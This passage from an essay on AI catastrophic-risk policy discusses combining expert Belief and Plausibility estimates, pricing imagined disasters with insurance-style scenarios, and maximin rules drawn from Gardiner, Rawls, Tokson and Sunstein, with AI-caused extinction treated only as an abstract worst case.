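(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 4.2%

The 32% also depends on the experts having separate evidence. Two people who have read the same papers shouldn't become more certain by agreeing, and Lohn recommends a form of averaging in that case. He acknowledges that the various rules for combining estimates can give strange results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief than probability.

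His practical advice doesn't depend on the choice of rule. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. The answers would at least show policymakers which of the experts in the table they were talking to. But no outcome could refute a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7%, because an expert who gives those numbers has ruled out almost nothing.

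### Pricing disasters nobody has listed

All of these statements require somebody to have thought of the catastrophe. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to identify more catastrophes. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and want to move as many as possible from the third group into the second.

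One model for assessing a risk without a single probability is a questionnaire from the US government's terrorism insurance programme. It describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. It gives the wind speed and the area of contamination, and asks insurers to estimate their losses.

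For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories, including which human or machine actions could have prevented the disaster. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate each disaster's yearly frequency λ and its average loss ξ. A coordinating body would add these to the estimates for disasters that have happened, publish the result and commission another story:

expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

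A disaster expected once in 10,000 years that would cost $50 billion adds $5 million to the total expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the total on average. But their proof assumes that underwriters' errors average out to zero. They concede that estimated losses from events that haven't happened can't be checked against reality, so if underwriters share a misconception about AI, imagining more disasters will repeat the error.

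The frequencies are harder to estimate than the losses. The Atlanta questionnaire is only about losses, which insurers can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. The chance of an attack at the exact corner and hour in a story is practically zero, so underwriters would have to decide how broad a range of similar attacks each story represents. If two ranges overlap, adding their frequencies counts some attacks twice. The total would also omit disasters nobody has imagined. The stories are therefore better evidence about which safeguards would help than about the total risk.

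### Planning for the worst case

A government that can't estimate even a rough probability can still compare outcomes. The best-known rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, illustrates it with two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the second looks much more sensible.

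Gardiner drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach. He was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, and thinks a government that waits for precise estimates may act far too late.

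Economists often object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, since its followers would give up any gain to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes a known probability, and maximin is meant for cases without one. He takes the second of Rawls's conditions more seriously, because eliminating the worst outcomes of AI could also mean losing large gains in health, safety and income that people care about. A society facing ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on preventing the first and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

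In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein wrote that the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy, but he allowed exceptions. In a 2024 article, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse and people would lose little by avoiding it. He considers strong precautions reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. But he observes that two older examples of where to apply the rule, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

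The rule is least helpful when both action and inaction could be catastrophic. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argued that because there are risks on every side, universal precaution would forbid every step, "including no step at all". Maximin avoids this paralysis as long as one worst case is worse than the other. Suppose the worst result of continuing to develop AI is human extinction, and the worst result of stopping is a pandemic that kills a billion people and that AI could have prevented. Maximin then requires stopping development, no matter how unlikely extinction is or how likely the pandemic is.

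If the pandemic could also kill everyone, the two worst cases are equal and maximin no longer favours either choice. Gardiner would count only "realistic" threats, which might exclude the deadlier pandemic or extinction by AI. But excluding a threat as unrealistic means judging that its probability is below some level, so a government that uses maximin still needs a defensible upper bound on the probability of every catastrophe it leaves out.
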